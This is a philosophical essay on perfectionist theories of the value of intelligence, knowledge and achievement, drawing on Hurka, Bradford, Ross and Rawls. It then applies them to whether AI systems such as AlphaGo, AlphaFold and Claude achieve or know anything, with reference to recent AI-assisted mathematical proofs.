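Minds score higher on Hurka's measures when they know more and explain more of what they know. The illustrative score can grow quickly. If someone's knowledge forms a perfect pyramid, in which each truth directly explains ten others, a pyramid with six levels contains 111,111 truths and scores 654,321, while one with ten levels contains 1,111,111,111 truths and scores 10,987,654,321. The larger mind knows ten thousand times as many truths, but its score is nearly seventeen thousand times as high, because its truths have more explanations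 above them on average.

Hurka would not accept these figures as they stand. He imagines dividing truths into a large but finite number of kinds, with each further truth of the same kind adding little or nothing. A mind would therefore gain almost nothing from memorising every telephone number. Extent also has an upper bound. But no human knows a truth of every kind or can keep more than a small part of a science in view at once, so a greater mind could be far better off than any of us before it reached these limits.

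A greater mind would have to do more than store information, since dominance depends on explanations the mind has worked out for itself. Hurka also wants beliefs to rest on evidence, and he doubts that the world is much better for containing thermometers that reliably give the right temperature. It would not matter if the greater mind found its work easy. Gwen Bradford measures the difficulty of an achievement by the effort it takes, so on her view a virtuoso violinist who plays a hard piece effortlessly has achieved nothing. Hurka thinks this is plainly wrong, and that the complexity of what the violinist does is enough to make it an achievement.

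On the narrow theory, rational excellence has no perfectionist value in a mind that has no human nature to develop. But the definitions of extent and dominance do not refer to human beings, and Hurka does not require that rationality be unique to us. A perfectionist could therefore apply the same measures to any kind of being that is essentially rational.

On Hurka's later view, a greater mind that really had knowledge would have more of that good than we do, as measured by extent and dominance, which rank a physicist's understanding above a list of isolated facts. Its life would not necessarily be better overall, because Hurka's list of goods also includes pleasure, virtue and friendship, and these measures do not determine how much knowledge would make up for having less of those.

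## Whether intelligence itself is good, or only what it does

Hurka's measures apply to beliefs and goals, so they rank what people do with their minds and not the minds themselves. That leaves it unclear what someone means by calling intelligence good in itself. They could mean any of these:

- The capacity is good. It is better for a being to be able to reason well, even if it never does so.
- The exercise is good. Reasoning well has value while someone is doing it.
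- The products are good. Proofs, theories and symphonies have value, and intelligence matters because people need it to make them.
- The combination is good. Reasoning well has value only, or mainly, when the person reasons about something worthwhile or cares about it in the right way.

Anyone who values only the products of intelligence thinks that intelligence is good as a means. But the four claims are easy to confuse, because people who can reason well usually do, and usually produce something valuable by doing so.

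Hardly any perfectionist argues that merely having the capacity for intelligence is good in itself. Gilabert quotes the traditional formula that the good for humans is the "exercise and development" of their capacities. Kauppinen (2009), in *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, defines welfare perfectionism as the view that well-being is the "(enjoyable)" exercise of the capacities characteristic of one's species, where the brackets leave open whether enjoyment is necessary. Hurka also values exercise. He thinks that when a chess master sees the position on the board as a single pattern of threats and weaknesses, seeing it this way can be good in itself, besides helping the master to win.

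The non-humanistic perfectionists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy value the products of intelligence. Moore, Mill and W. D. Ross each held a version of the combination claim.

### Worlds that differ in one respect

Moore's isolation test, in which we imagine a thing existing entirely alone, is hard to apply to intelligence. Reasoning has to be about something, and it is difficult to picture a universe that contains an act of understanding but nothing to understand.

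Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, used a comparison that avoids this problem. He asked readers to imagine two states of the universe with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, and with pleasure going to the virtuous to the same extent in both. The people in one understand the nature and laws of the universe far better than the people in the other. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the one with greater understanding was better.

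Since the two have equal pleasure, a hedonist has to call them equally good, which is hard to believe. However, we also have to suppose that the extra understanding brings nobody any extra enjoyment, even the enjoyment of understanding. Nobody has met a case like that, and our preference may be a habit formed in a world where understanding is useful.

The comparison also shows less than a successful isolation test would, because both universes already contain virtue and pleasure. At most, it shows that understanding improves a universe of that kind. Moore thought that knowledge has little or no value by itself but adds a great deal to the best things, such as the appreciation of beauty. He could agree with Ross about the two universes and still think that understanding would be nearly worthless where nobody cared about anything.

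According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross*, Ross held that knowledge as a mere condition of the intellect is no better than pleasure. He thought it better only when it at least partly fulfils a desire for knowledge, because that desire is virtuous. By "intelligence" he evidently meant the understanding that someone has, not the power to acquire it, since he writes of improving other people's condition in respect of virtue, intelligence or pleasure, and a few pages later lists the main goods as virtue, knowledge and pleasure.

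### The genius who sleeps

Imagine two worlds that differ only in the brain of one woman, who sleeps without dreaming from birth until her death at eighty. In one world her brain is ordinary. In the other, she would have surpassed Newton if she had woken up, but nobody finds out.

The second world does not seem better in any way. If her death there feels like a greater waste, that is because we regret the thinking she never did, which is a reason to value the exercise of intelligence and not the capacity for it. Aristotle drew the same conclusion about people who have every excellence but sleep through life. Her capacities might affect how other people ought to treat her, but that is a different question from whether they make her life or the world better.

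A harder case is a physicist who falls asleep at fifty and sleeps dreamlessly for thirty years. She keeps all her knowledge, since knowledge is a lasting state and not an activity. Hurka suggests that the value of knowing something at a given time depends on what it helps a person understand at that time, so explanations the person has forgotten no longer count. But the physicist has forgotten nothing, so Hurka's account seems to imply that her life contains great theoretical excellence throughout. This conclusion is strange, which suggests that knowledge has most of its value when somebody is thinking with it.

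### The man who counts grass

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, argued that human beings enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. People who can do both generally prefer chess to checkers and algebra to arithmetic. He called this the Aristotelian Principle, but he offered it as a fact about motivation. In his view, something is good for a person because of its place in the plan of life that the person would choose after careful and fully informed deliberation. Most people's plans will include developing their talents because they enjoy it.

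Rawls wanted to show that his account of the good would survive if this psychology were false. He imagined an intelligent man who makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that if this is the man's nature, and nothing can change it, then counting grass is good for him.

Most perfectionists would reject that conclusion, but they would disagree about the rest of the man's life. He has a great capacity, uses it whenever he works, and produces solutions that may be very fine. If the exercise or the products are good, his life already contains a good deal of value, all of it from work he treats as a chore. On Ross's condition it contains much less, since he has no desire for the knowledge he gains. Mill would also rate him low. Hurka explains that Mill thought reading poetry has no value for a reader who takes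 no pleasure in it, and this man takes his pleasure in grass, not mathematics.

Mill's standard seems too harsh here. A proof that the man worked out and understands is surely worth something, even if he wanted only the fee. But his life would be better if he came to love the work. Someone who values only the exercise of intelligence cannot explain why, unless loving the work made him better at it.

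### An intricate but pointless project

Rawls remarks that people can elaborate almost any activity, and that a prisoner might invent new ways of doing daily routines he would otherwise do without thinking. Suppose the grass-counter does the same with his hobby. He designs sampling methods, builds instruments, trains assistants, and after twenty years completes an exact census of every lawn in Toronto.

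His census does well on both of Hurka's measures. It has considerable extent, because it covers a whole city for two decades, and a lot of dominance, because he achieves many other goals as means to it. On Hurka's simplest scoring, if four tasks serve two intermediate goals, and these serve one final goal, the tasks get one point each, the intermediate goals three each, and the final goal seven. The total is 17, compared with seven for seven unconnected goals, and it is the same whether the final goal is a vaccine or a census of lawns.

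Hurka's refinements do not help much with the grass-counter. He gives more credit for variety and precision, but the census involves many different skills and is extremely precise. He also accepts that doing things simply has value, and suggests giving extra credit to a step that serves several goals at once, though he isn't sure how to combine this with credit for complexity. That might count against someone who takes twenty steps where two would do, but a census planned with no wasted steps would still be pointless.

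Someone could accept the result, since Hurka admires chess, which is pointless in the same sense. The census would then be a great achievement that interests only one man. This position is consistent, and it may be right for a project that does no harm.

### The brilliant torturer

The idea that intelligence is good in itself is much harder to accept when the project is torture. Imagine a man who spends years devising and carrying out an ingenious plan to make hundreds of people suffer. His plan, like the census, scores well on Hurka's measures. Kant thought that coolness makes a scoundrel more abominable as well as more dangerous, and Rawls observes that without a sense of justice, intellect may only make people better at overriding the legitimate claims of others.

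One repair is to add moral virtue to the list of goods. Hurka takes virtues to be fitting attitudes to other goods and evils, so it is good to care about other people's happiness for its own sake and evil to want to destroy it. The torturer's delight in suffering then counts against him. The repair hardly affects the grass-counter, who wishes nobody any harm, though we might think his devotion is out of proportion to its object.

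The evil of the torturer's cruelty may not be enough to outweigh the value of his plan. Hurka argues that an attitude always has less value than its object, because otherwise pain together with compassion for it would be better than no pain at all. If vice has a similar limit, the evil of the torturer's cruelty is always smaller than the evil of the suffering he enjoys. The value of his plan, however, grows with its intricacy. If all three could be measured on one scale, with the suffering at −10, the cruelty at −5 and the plan at +17, the total would be +2, and the world would be better for what he did. Hurka can avoid this by giving achievement much less weight, but he would then also have to give less weight to admirable achievements.

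Hurka has also suggested that an evil goal might cancel the value of achieving it. But if only the final goal loses its points, the other six goals in the example keep ten of the 17. He thinks the earlier goals in a plan should keep their value when the final goal fails. That seems right for a climber who trains superbly and never reaches the summit, but wrong for the torturer, whose skilful preparations are no better than the torture they were for.

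The more thorough solution is to let the worth of the final goal affect the value of everything people do for its sake. The torturer's preparations then have no value and the grass-counter's have little. But the theory now needs an independent account of which goals are worth pursuing, and a strict account may exclude chess and golf along with counting grass. It must also treat achievement and knowledge differently, though Hurka had tried to measure them in the same way. The worth of the object seems to matter a great deal for achievements, but much less for knowledge.

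If intelligence has value only in the right combination, we can still ask whether the value belongs to the intelligence or to the whole. Hurka distinguishes two answers. Either the parts keep the value they had separately and the whole has some extra value, or the parts themselves become better when they come together. He points out that both answers can give the same total value, so the choice between them matters little. The more important question is whether adding intelligence to a life with no worthy objects would make that life better. On the strict combination view, it would not.

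### The ability to reach goals

The sleeper, the grass-counter and the torturer are all highly intelligent by the definitions that researchers commonly use. Klotz (2026) reviews several of these definitions in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. Psychologists use *g*, a single factor inferred from the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Among AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

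These definitions treat intelligence as a capacity that a system has whatever it is doing, and perfectionists have least reason to value the bare capacity. Legg and Hutter's definition also takes the goals as given, so a skilled torturer is as intelligent as a skilled doctor. Aristotle called this kind of ability cleverness.

Klotz prefers to treat "intelligent" as a judgement about how someone handles a particular situation. Like "brave", the word then both describes and evaluates their behaviour. This is closer to what perfectionists admire, because it concerns the exercise of intelligence. But the torturer also handles his situation well, unless the judgement covers his ends as well as his means.

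The philosopher Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. She criticises OpenAI for defining artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for defining superhuman AI by its performance on a vast array of tasks. She argues that if outperforming people at tasks were enough, we could have called the computer Colossus superhuman in the Second World War, because it broke codes faster than people could. She thinks these definitions leave out much of what people value in human thought, such as wisdom, insight and moral intelligence.

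When Vallor put this to Bengio, Bengio asked why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain performs. He may be right that it could, and so that a machine could have understanding and judgement, but it would not follow that outperforming people amounts to having them. The two may well go together, since an agent that could reach its goals in almost any environment would probably need to know a lot about how those environments work. A perfectionist can treat its success as evidence of understanding, but would still want to know whether it can tell which goals are worth reaching and, on some views, whether it is conscious.

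### Surviving and living well

People also praise intelligence for making our species successful. Klotz separates this from the perfectionist's claim by distinguishing survival value, a trait's contribution to the persistence of a species, from instrumental and intrinsic value. He argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence has survival value. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, while human intelligence has produced nuclear weapons that could threaten our survival.

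Klotz's comparison of ages is weaker than it looks, because it is between a single species, humans, and a whole group of related species. Humans also belong to groups that are hundreds of millions of years old. His argument that general intelligence brings its own dangers is more persuasive, since no other species builds weapons that could destroy it.

Neither argument counts against the intrinsic value of intelligence, and Klotz accepts that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be good whether or not they help a species to last. He replies that we still have to ask whether these goods are worth the risks. Perfectionists should agree, because extinction would end the activities they value. If humans destroyed themselves next century, they would still have understood things that no horseshoe crab ever will, but everything that later generations might have understood would be lost.

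## Knowledge and achievement, and whether AI systems can have them

Perfectionists usually give knowledge and achievement as their examples of intelligence put to good use. Hurka's measures for ranking these goods apply only when somebody knows or achieves something. That was safe to assume when the only candidates were people. But in 2016 a computer program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and in 2026 AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. So it now matters what a being must be like for its successes to count as achievements and its correct answers as knowledge.

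### Process, product and effort

Much recent discussion starts from Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015). Bradford holds that an achievement consists of a process and its product, where the process is difficult and competently causes the product. Karlan's *Human achievement and artificial intelligence* (2023) uses Mount Everest to illustrate why the process matters. A climber and a helicopter passenger may both reach the summit, but only the climber has achieved anything by getting there.

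The competence condition excludes luck. Suppose a cleaner spends an exhausting night moving shelves in a laboratory and knocks over two bottles whose contents combine into a vaccine. The work was hard and the vaccine is wonderful, but the cleaner had no idea that moving shelves would produce it. On Bradford's account, people cause a product competently when they have enough justified true beliefs about what they are doing and how it brings the product about.

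Because Bradford measures difficulty by effort, proving a deep theorem is difficult and adding 3 and 5 is not. Karlan notes that the sum might be hard for a creature with a different kind of mind, so difficulty depends on both the task and who is doing it.

Bradford gives a perfectionist explanation of why achievements are valuable. Effort exercises the will, competence exercises reason, and exercising these capacities to a high degree is good in itself. In one of her examples, two novelists write books of similar quality, one after overcoming great personal and professional obstacles and the other with ease. Bradford thinks the novelist who struggled has achieved something more valuable. The theory is neat because the definition of achievement seems to guarantee its value. Nobody could meet the conditions of effort and competence without exercising will and reason.

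### Whether effort is what matters

In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), Sukaina Hirji objects that this view gives the wrong results in some central cases because it focuses on a single capacity, the will. She thinks an achievement can get its value from a wider range of human capacities, including creativity.

The two novelists show why one might agree with her. If one of them wrote easily because she had an unusually rich imagination, her ease is a sign of the kind of excellence a perfectionist should admire. If the other's main obstacles were a noisy neighbour and a broken typewriter, finishing the book showed determination, but it is hard to believe that overcoming them made writing it a greater literary achievement.

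Bradford can reply that ease usually comes from earlier effort. Hurka's effortless violinist has practised for years, and we can count the practice as part of the process. This reply works for most virtuosos, but not for someone who was more gifted from the start. It also commits a perfectionist to the awkward claim that the better someone's abilities are, the less valuable it is to use them on any given task.

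The dispute matters for minds greater than ours. On the effort account, a mind that solved our hardest problems without effort would achieve nothing by doing so. To achieve anything, it would have to find problems that were hard for it. On Hirji's account, the same solutions could be great achievements, provided they came from reason and imagination.

### AlphaGo's victory

The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. Its developer, DeepMind, had trained neural networks to judge positions and propose moves, first on records of human games and then on games the program played against itself. During a match, the program searched ahead from the moves it rated highest. In the second game it played an excellent move that DeepMind estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times.

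Phillip Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that AlphaGo's win has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford describes them, and that the achievement belongs to the system itself. Some of this is easy to accept. A long process led to a product, the won games. AlphaGo did not win by luck, since it chose its moves using good estimates of who was winning.

If Kieval is right, Bradford's theory has a problem, because it grounds the value of achievements in distinctively human capacities and AlphaGo is not human. Some achievements might then have no value, although the definition was supposed to guarantee that they all do. We would also have to say that Lee's play is valuable because a human being achieved it, rather than because it is an achievement.

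One reply is to deny that AlphaGo made any effort. Karlan points out that the program can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds, and calls Go "the easiest thing in the world for AlphaGo". Those games used a great deal of computing power, but that doesn't show effort, since a kettle uses more electricity to boil more water and doesn't try harder. When people make an effort, they keep going although they are tired or bored or would rather do something else, and nothing in AlphaGo corresponds to wanting to stop. I think this reply succeeds for AlphaGo if Bradford is right about effort.

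It is less decisive on Hirji's view, where the question is partly about creativity. Karlan cites Marta Halina's argument that such programs have some marks of creative intelligence, such as the ability to build and evaluate possible scenarios, but lack others, such as the ability to use their skill outside a single domain.

Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo meets the competence condition, because on many accounts it lacks the beliefs and desires it would need to act for reasons. This argument is weaker. Karlan does not accept Bradford's account of competence as justified true belief, and prefers one based on an agent's capacities and dispositions. AlphaGo plainly has a reliable disposition to find winning moves, so on that account the doubt can only be about whether it is an agent.

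Another reply is that the achievement belongs to AlphaGo's makers. Building AlphaGo was difficult and DeepMind's engineers did it competently, so they certainly achieved something. But none of them could have found the moves that beat Lee, and we don't say that a chess teacher wins her pupil's tournaments. If the moves were not the engineers' achievement or the program's, they were excellent moves that nobody achieved. That position is coherent, and no stranger than admiring a snowflake, which nobody achieved either.

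A perfectionist could instead widen the theory and say that exercising will and reason is good in any being that has them. Hurka's imagined planet of reasoning creatures already suggested that a good should not lose its value because others share it. This also removes Kieval's puzzle. If a system has the capacities that make achievement valuable, its achievements have value like ours; otherwise, it has only done something that looks like an achievement from outside. But human nature would then no longer explain why will and reason are good. Objective-goods perfectionists never relied on that explanation, but Bradford may not want to give it up.

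### Whether machines spoil human achievement

Lee retired from professional Go in 2019. He explained that even if he became the best player, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan considers whether Lee had lost something of value, and mostly thinks he had not.

If the universe had only five Go players, all of them bad, one would still be the greatest of all time, but that would be worth very little. If two superb players played a long series of close games and one always narrowly won, nearly all the value would be in the games and hardly any in the winner's ranking. So AlphaGo took a title from Lee Sedol but did not reduce the value of the games he had played. Karlan adds that a fighter jet can outpace Usain Bolt over 400 metres, and nobody thinks less of sprinters for that.

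The jet comparison works partly because a jet isn't an agent, which Karlan acknowledges by saying that the superhuman performance of "non-agential technologies" has no bearing on human achievement. A machine that could achieve things would be more like a faster runner, but the argument about ranking would still hold, since a faster runner doesn't make anyone else's race worthless either.

Mathematics is a harder case than sport. Bolt can run another race tomorrow, but only one person or group can be the first to solve a problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré 2026) reports that Alpöge described feeling the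 loss of "a principal guiding light". Because he had helped to find the proof, he had lost a goal rather than a ranking. That goal gave many smaller goals their point, which on Hurka's measure of dominance is a large part of what makes a long project valuable. Other goals may replace it, but if machines reach those first too, the loss will recur.

Karlan similarly worries that in some fields, including parts of science, machines may leave people unable to achieve valuable things at all. Difficult achievements also take time, training and money, so in an unequal society AI may make excellence easier for the well-off to reach and harder for everyone else. Machines could have these effects without achieving anything themselves, even if they had no more agency than a jet.

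### True answers, good grounds and understanding

To know an answer, someone must believe it on good grounds, and it must be correct. A pocket calculator displays true sums without knowing any arithmetic, and Hurka, as we saw, doubts that accurate thermometers make the world much better. Understanding why an answer is correct requires more than knowing it. Much of what Hurka values as dominance is this kind of understanding, because it consists of explanations a person has worked out.

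Even people can have good grounds for a belief without understanding why it is true. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge used an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain simple test, then other polynomial formulas can undo it. Anyone patient enough can check a counterexample by calculation, and will then have excellent grounds for believing that the conjecture is false, but may still not understand why it is false.

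The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Its proof takes up 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich on such a check: "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." He expects to be convinced eventually, but says he has to do the work. Other mathematicians are in the same position with other results. On 5 November 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, ran the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs".

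We also have to ask whether machines have beliefs at all. Some philosophers think a belief is any state that guides action, combines with other beliefs and changes in response to evidence. A machine could have beliefs in this sense. Others think belief requires more, perhaps consciousness. Karlan sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently complicated AI system could not have cognition or agency, but wrote in 2023 that almost everyone agreed existing systems lacked most of what agency requires.

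AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, shows how far reliable answers can go without belief or understanding. Given the sequence of amino acids in a protein, it predicts the shape into which the protein folds. By 2020, decades of laboratory work had established about 170,000 structures, and by 2024 AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million. Biologists routinely use its predictions without testing them, though nobody knows a general principle that would explain them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* draws a trilemma from this, because the following claims all look plausible and cannot all be true:

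- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories or principles that are.
- Nothing can be scientific knowledge if no human being has any way of grasping it.

We know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because we know the laws that govern its orbit. A guru who had a good record of predicting Nobel Prizes but knew no such laws would not have scientific knowledge in the same way. The paper proposes that AlphaFold may embody a principle of protein folding that no person can read off from it, and that this principle may still be part of scientific knowledge. The proposal relies on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social body and need not be in any scientist's head.

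That may be the right view of science, but it gives perfectionists little of what they value. When Ross compared two universes, he judged the one whose people understood more to be better, and a principle that exists only inside AlphaFold adds nothing to anyone's understanding. Unless AlphaFold itself grasps the principle, which few would claim, its predictions are immensely useful but hardly more of an excellence than the readings of a very good thermometer.

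### Whether AI systems make discoveries

Many scientists already credit AI systems with discoveries, but philosophers have been more reluctant. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman set out the reasons for this reluctance and reject them.

In 1974 farmers digging a well found fragments of the Terracotta Army, the clay soldiers buried to guard the tomb of China's first emperor. In 2004 Neil Shubin and colleagues, after years of searching in the Canadian Arctic, found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals. Most people would say Shubin's team made a scientific discovery and the farmers did not. The usual explanation is that the fossil hunters were competent in their field, were aware of the strengths and limits of their methods, and had a broad knowledge of biology and geology, which they used to decide where to look. Critics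 say that AI systems lack all three qualities.

Duede and Friedman reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a regular blip in the output of a new radio telescope. She called it "scruff" and could not explain it. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and others worked out that it came from a pulsar, a new kind of astronomical object. It would be absurd to deny that she discovered it, so Duede and Friedman conclude that competence, self-awareness and broad knowledge are common among discoverers but not essential. On their view, a discovery either reveals a gap in what science can explain or bridges a gap between a well-defined problem and its solution. They argue that AI systems do both and so make discoveries, but that this does not make them scientists or candidates for prizes.

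The Bell Burnell case is not enough to support their argument. She lacked a theory of what she had seen, but she showed a kind of competence in telling an unusual signal from ordinary noise and thinking it worth following up when it would have been easy to ignore. At most, the case shows that a discoverer can manage with less than the critics demand.

Even if Duede and Friedman are right, their view is of little use to perfectionists. If a discovery requires no particular capacities in the discoverer, then making one is not evidence of excellence. The farmers did the world a great service without using any archaeological skill, and a system that bridged gaps without skill would be like them. Perfectionists want to know whether a system has the capacities that Duede and Friedman regard as optional.

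### The invariant subspace problem

A result from December 2026 is a better test than AlphaGo because the system that produced it also wrote out its reasoning. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place. Similarly, any linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates maps at least one line into itself. Such a line is an example of an invariant subspace, a part of a space that a transformation maps into itself. Hilbert spaces, the setting for much of mathematical physics, can have infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

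The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for compact operators. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that it is no in the more general setting of Banach spaces. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that it is yes for Hilbert spaces, but withdrew it when a gap was found. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that settles the question in the negative by giving a bounded operator with no such subspace.

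**The product.** An operator of the required kind exists, and the evidence for it is very strong. Anthropic supplied a Lean version of the proof, and its researchers read and confirmed the argument. A computer can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to judge whether it is the statement they meant. Anthropic lists the differences between the Lean and written versions, such as a factor of two in one estimate. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof that passed three separate checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. When they removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the claim false, the proof failed, as it should.

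Claude's route to the proof is good evidence of competence rather than luck. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated result about hyperinvariant subspaces, which are mapped into themselves by every operator that commutes with the given one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of that release, notes that the result left the ordinary invariant subspace problem untouched. Claude read part of OpenAI's construction on 5 November, while working on the problem, and had a proof on 14 November.

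Both constructions use finite blocks that have to be kept apart. OpenAI's does this with projections that commute with the operator. But the range of such a projection is an invariant subspace of the operator, and the new proof had to rule out invariant subspaces. Claude's version drops the projections and couples copies of the same block through small disturbances. This removes exactly the feature that made the old construction unsuitable, which is what we would expect from someone who understood how it worked.

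Duede and Friedman observe that when a language model gives reasons, we have no way of knowing that these are *its* reasons. This is a serious problem when a model explains a medical diagnosis. It matters less for a proof, because the written steps justify the theorem regardless of what happened inside the system that wrote them. The worry about AlphaFold does not arise here either, because people can read the steps that derive the result from established mathematics.

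A finished proof does not show how much effort went into it, but Anthropic has published a fuller account of an earlier result from 2026. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Sumner mostly contributed messages like "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

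This looks much more like effort than anything AlphaGo did. There were failures, doubt and persistence, and without the encouragement Claude might well have stopped. But a human mathematician who goes on after 650 failures has to overcome discouragement, and it isn't clear that Claude had anything like that to overcome. The 31 million tokens (fragments of text) it produced, like AlphaGo's millions of games, measure only the quantity of work. Bradford's condition is about the will, and the evidence doesn't settle whether Claude met it. Part of the uncertainty is about whether Claude feels anything, which matters for welfare as much as for achievement.

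The same account is also relevant to the capacities that critics of AI discovery say are missing. Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that its result was new, had copies of itself search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch, and recommended that a human number theorist check it, as a researcher would who knows that she can be wrong. It judged its own abilities less well, since it began by doubting that it could make any progress. The proof also combined recent papers on the zeros with work by Enrico Bombieri from 2000, so Halina's complaint that AlphaGo was confined to one narrow domain has much less force here.

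**Knowledge.** Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem is true, and Claude produced the grounds for it. If beliefs are states that guide reasoning and respond to evidence, something in the system believed the result on excellent grounds during the work. It is less clear how long the belief lasted. A language model does not normally change what it learned in training as it works, so when a session ends, its conclusions survive only in the text it has written. A later session of the same model would have to read the paper to learn the result.

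Replacing OpenAI's projections is evidence of understanding, because it required seeing why the earlier construction stopped short. We would also like to know whether Claude could say which other problems the method might solve and where it would fail. A good specialist could answer such questions, and we can ask Claude without guessing about its inner life. Go Check Yourself notes that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a step-by-step explanation of the construction, so people can now ask each other these questions too. Nobody has yet written one for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge puts at more than 250,000 pages.

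If the counterexample is an achievement, it is not Claude's alone. OpenAI's system supplied a construction, Anthropic's researchers trained the model and improved the paper, and mathematicians had spent decades finding out which approaches fail. Shared achievements are common in science, and people argue over the credit. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, Spanish mathematicians said that the method was theirs. According to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), the company then corrected its announcement to acknowledge their contribution.

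Crediting only the people is less plausible here than it was for AlphaGo. DeepMind's engineers set out to build a program that would win at Go, and it won. Anthropic's researchers wanted a model that was good at mathematics, but they did not come up with the idea of coupling the blocks. Even Alpöge, who guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is much harder to believe that a careful, original piece of reasoning is nobody's achievement than to believe this of a snowflake. On Hirji's account, the natural conclusion is that Claude achieved something, at least if it reasons at all. On Bradford's, that depends on whether Claude has a will, and a proof is no evidence that it does.

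## Excellence and welfare

Excellence may not benefit the person who has it. Even if a proof is a real achievement, for example, the person or machine that found it may be no better off. Critics see this as a central weakness of perfectionism. They also argue that pleasure and pain matter even when they have no connection with excellence, and that perfectionism seems to give little weight to people who don't excel at much.

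Welfare perfectionists hold that faring well consists in developing one's nature or best capacities. Unlike other perfectionists, they therefore cannot accept that excellent people sometimes fare badly.

### Excellent people who fare badly

A show dog that matches every point of its breed standard is an excellent specimen, but it has a poor life if it spends most of it in a cage. Sumner (1995), in *The Subjectivity of Welfare*, argues that a life can have several kinds of value, and that welfare is the value it has for the individual whose life it is. Subjective theories can explain what makes a life good for a particular person, because they trace her welfare to her own interests, attitudes and concerns. Sumner thinks that objective theories, including Aristotle's, have no good alternative explanation, and concludes that no objective theory of welfare can be correct.

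Welfare perfectionists can explain why a champion show dog kept in a cage is not flourishing as a dog. Breeders wrote the breed standard for their own purposes, and a dog's nature includes running, sniffing and keeping company.

They have more trouble with another of Sumner's examples, a talented but miserable philosopher who gives up philosophy for a laid-back life. He uses far fewer of his abilities but is much happier. Most people would say he is better off, although his life now contains less excellence.

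Haybron (2007), in *Well-Being and Virtue*, considers two replies to Sumner. The first is that an excellent person enjoys excellent activity, as Aristotelians think, so the miserable philosopher was not excellent. But Sumner needs only the claim that he was more excellent before he quit than afterwards. Haybron adds that someone who washes a leper out of compassion and duty, without enjoying it, has surely done something virtuous. The second reply is that the philosopher chose a profession that did not suit his nature, and so did not live excellently. However, he was good at philosophy, and the main reason for calling his choice a mistake is that it made him miserable. The reply therefore seems to rely on the idea of faring badly that perfectionism was supposed to explain.

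Haybron also argues that a vicious person can fare well. Genghis Khan directed the slaughter of tens of millions of people and seems to have had a long and successful life by his own standards. In case the historical record doesn't support this, Haybron invents an equally ruthless "Shmengis Khan", who has the unwavering support of loving friends and family. No decent parent would want such a life for a child, but Haybron explains this by saying that parents want their children to be good people whether or not it benefits them. The example is a problem for Aristotelians, who count justice and kindness among the excellences. It is less of a problem for Hurka's original theory, which can rate a successful warlord highly for practical excellence.

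### Whether a person's good must appeal to them

In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person must connect with something that would appeal to him, at least somewhat, if he were thinking rationally and knew what was at stake. Philosophers call this the resonance requirement. It explains what seems wrong with telling the unhappy philosopher that his career is good for him when nothing about it appeals to him.

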